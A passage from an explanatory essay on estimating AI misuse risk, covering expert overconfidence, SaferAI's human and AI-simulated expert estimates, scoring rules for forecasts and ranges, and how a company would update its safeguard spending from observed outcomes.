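When researchers can check the answers, they find that most people's ranges are too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, note that 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and university students for intervals about the technology industry and the university. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

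This matters for both intervals and probability distributions. If each of the company's three ranges had only a 50% chance of containing the true value, the calculated bounds of $10,000 and $1 billion would guarantee very little.

The effect on a mean can be larger still. Suppose an expert gives $1 million to $100 million as a 90% interval for the damage per success, and an analyst fits a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The mean is about $27 million. If the range is really a 50% interval, the lognormal mean is about $3.4 billion. The median is $10 million in both cases, and the means differ only because more probability lies outside the range in the second. A different distribution would give different means, but an analyst who relies on a range that is too narrow can miss most of the expected harm.

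The way an analyst asks the question can reduce experts' overconfidence. SaferAI's four questions cover the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and a level of confidence. They come from the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which experts state how confident they are in their range instead of giving a 90% interval.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested these four questions with specialists in public health and ecology. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so about 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier studies. In the two experiments that compared formats, the four questions tended to do better than asking for a range at a fixed confidence level. The specialists were estimating disease rates and animal populations, which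 are more familiar quantities than the effect of a future AI system on ransomware, so SaferAI's experts may not have done as well.

### Human and simulated experts

Nobody can yet check SaferAI's ranges against the truth, so Murray and colleagues tested whether its nine human experts were more cautious when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's range on each estimate and the distance of the expert's best guess from the group mean. A high correlation means the expert gave wider ranges when they were further from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

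Murray and colleagues conclude that some experts adjusted their ranges appropriately while others may have been consistently over- or underconfident, but the evidence for this is limited. An expert who cut every range in half would have the same rank correlation, so even a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with severe overconfidence. An expert with better information than the others could also be right to give a narrow range far from the mean. As Murray and colleagues note, the whole group could be far from the truth.

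Other checks found that one expert's estimate for a world with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however difficult. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

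The five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much lower estimates of quantities than the humans did and agreed with each other more. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five were the same model with different character descriptions. They were also less consistent than the humans in matching the width of their ranges to how far their estimates were from the group's.

For some risk factors, the simulated estimates of AI's effect were lower for a harder task than for an easier one. This contradicted the prompt, which said that an AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each task was to the attack, or that its estimates may have reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than their own ranking did. An analyst who used only the simulated experts would get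 narrow ranges and close agreement, and could easily mistake these for signs that the risk is well understood.

### Scoring a distribution

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports r, the expected score is

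q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting r = q. A rule that rewards honesty this way is called strictly proper. The logarithmic score, −ln(the probability given to what happened), is also strictly proper, but its penalty is infinite when a forecaster says an event is impossible and it then occurs.

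Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this harshness encourages forecasters with a wide range of estimates to report the higher end. They note in a footnote that such forecasters score best by reporting the mean, though the median might better describe their true belief. If someone thinks a probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the mean is about 0.5%, which is near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale. But for a single decision about expected harm, the estimate that scores best is also the right one to use, because that decision depends on the mean.

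For a quantity such as annual damage, an analyst can calculate the Brier score at every possible threshold and add up the results:

score = ∫ (F(x) − 1[outcome ≤ x])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is x or less, and the bracketed term is 1 if the outcome is x or less and 0 otherwise. The company can't score its distribution for H this way, because H is an average over chance and the company will observe only actual attacks and losses. To score the forecast against those, it would first have to simulate the chance variation in attacks and losses, which SaferAI's models leave out.

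Scoring also needs someone to observe the outcome, and after an existential catastrophe there may be nobody left to do so. If there is no such catastrophe by 2100, the logarithmic score (lower is better) will be 0.001 for a forecast of 0.12% and 0.22 for one of 20%, so the sceptics will look better even if the risk was 20%.

### Scoring a range

The simplest test of an expert's ranges is their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Even 20 questions can reveal serious overconfidence. If the expert's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, there is only about a 1% chance that 14 or fewer of the 20 will contain it. If they contain it only half the time, there is about a 2% chance that 15 or more will. This assumes that the questions are independent and similar to the ones the decision depends on.

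Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. An expert could give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one and achieve exactly 90%. The interval score prevents this by penalising width as well as misses. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. Suppose a successful attack does $60 million of damage:

| Stated 90% interval, in millions of dollars | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
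|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| 20 to 80 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 to 50 | 30 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 230 |

The factor of 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss, and it makes the 5th and 95th percentiles the best endpoints to report. The interval score therefore works only for ranges with a stated probability, which a bare interval lacks. A single outcome outside a bare interval proves it wrong, but outcomes inside give no reason to prefer it to a wider one. If the levels of the company's fuzzy interval bound probabilities, at least half of all outcomes should fall within its cut at level 0.5. A much lower share would count against the fuzzy interval, but a share of 100% would not.

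In *Forecasting with imprecise probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved more generally that no scoring rule whose score is a single real number can be strictly proper for forecasters who give a lower and an upper probability for an event.

It is hard to design a scoring rule that rewards honest reports of both ranges and single probabilities. A forecaster who reports 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Suppose a report of "20% to 80%" also gets a score that doesn't depend on the outcome. If that score is worse than 0.25, someone who believes the range does better by reporting 50%. If it is better than 0.25, someone who believes 50% does better by reporting the range. If it is 0.25, neither gets a better score by reporting honestly.

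The proof assumes that the score is a single number. Seidenfeld and colleagues also constructed a scoring rule that uses several numbers, with the later ones used only to break ties. This rule rewards honest ranges, but only from forecasters who follow particular decision rules, such as judging each report by its worst expected score. The theorem therefore means that an organisation can't rank precise and imprecise forecasters by a single-number score and expect honest reports from both. Because it concerns incentives, it doesn't show that a range wrongly describes what someone knows.

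### Learning from results

Forecasters have begun to learn from outcomes in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. For one of the four, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

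These results are little help in deciding whose extinction estimates to believe. Forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk (the correlation was close to zero). Taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy on the resolved questions, but that doesn't show it would help on a question where all the forecasters might share the same bias.

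Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, where evaluators can build up a track record. Narayanan also co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which collects such forecasts every month from 339 experts. In its 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Evaluators can check at most one of these forecasts, because at most one scenario will happen.

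The company's estimates are easier to test than estimates of extinction risk or the worldwide cost of crime. Suppose the company records 30 misuse attempts in a year and none succeeds. Its range for the success rate, 0.1% to 10%, stays the same, because 30 failures are possible at every rate in the range. But that result is much less likely at 10% than at 0.1%, so a company that started with the log-uniform distribution would lower its mean estimate of the success rate from 2.15% to about 1.0%. If its other estimates stayed the same, the expected value of H would fall from $18.1 million to about $8.6 million. The company should still buy the safeguard at $2 million, but the highest price it should pay would fall from about $9 million to $4.3 million.
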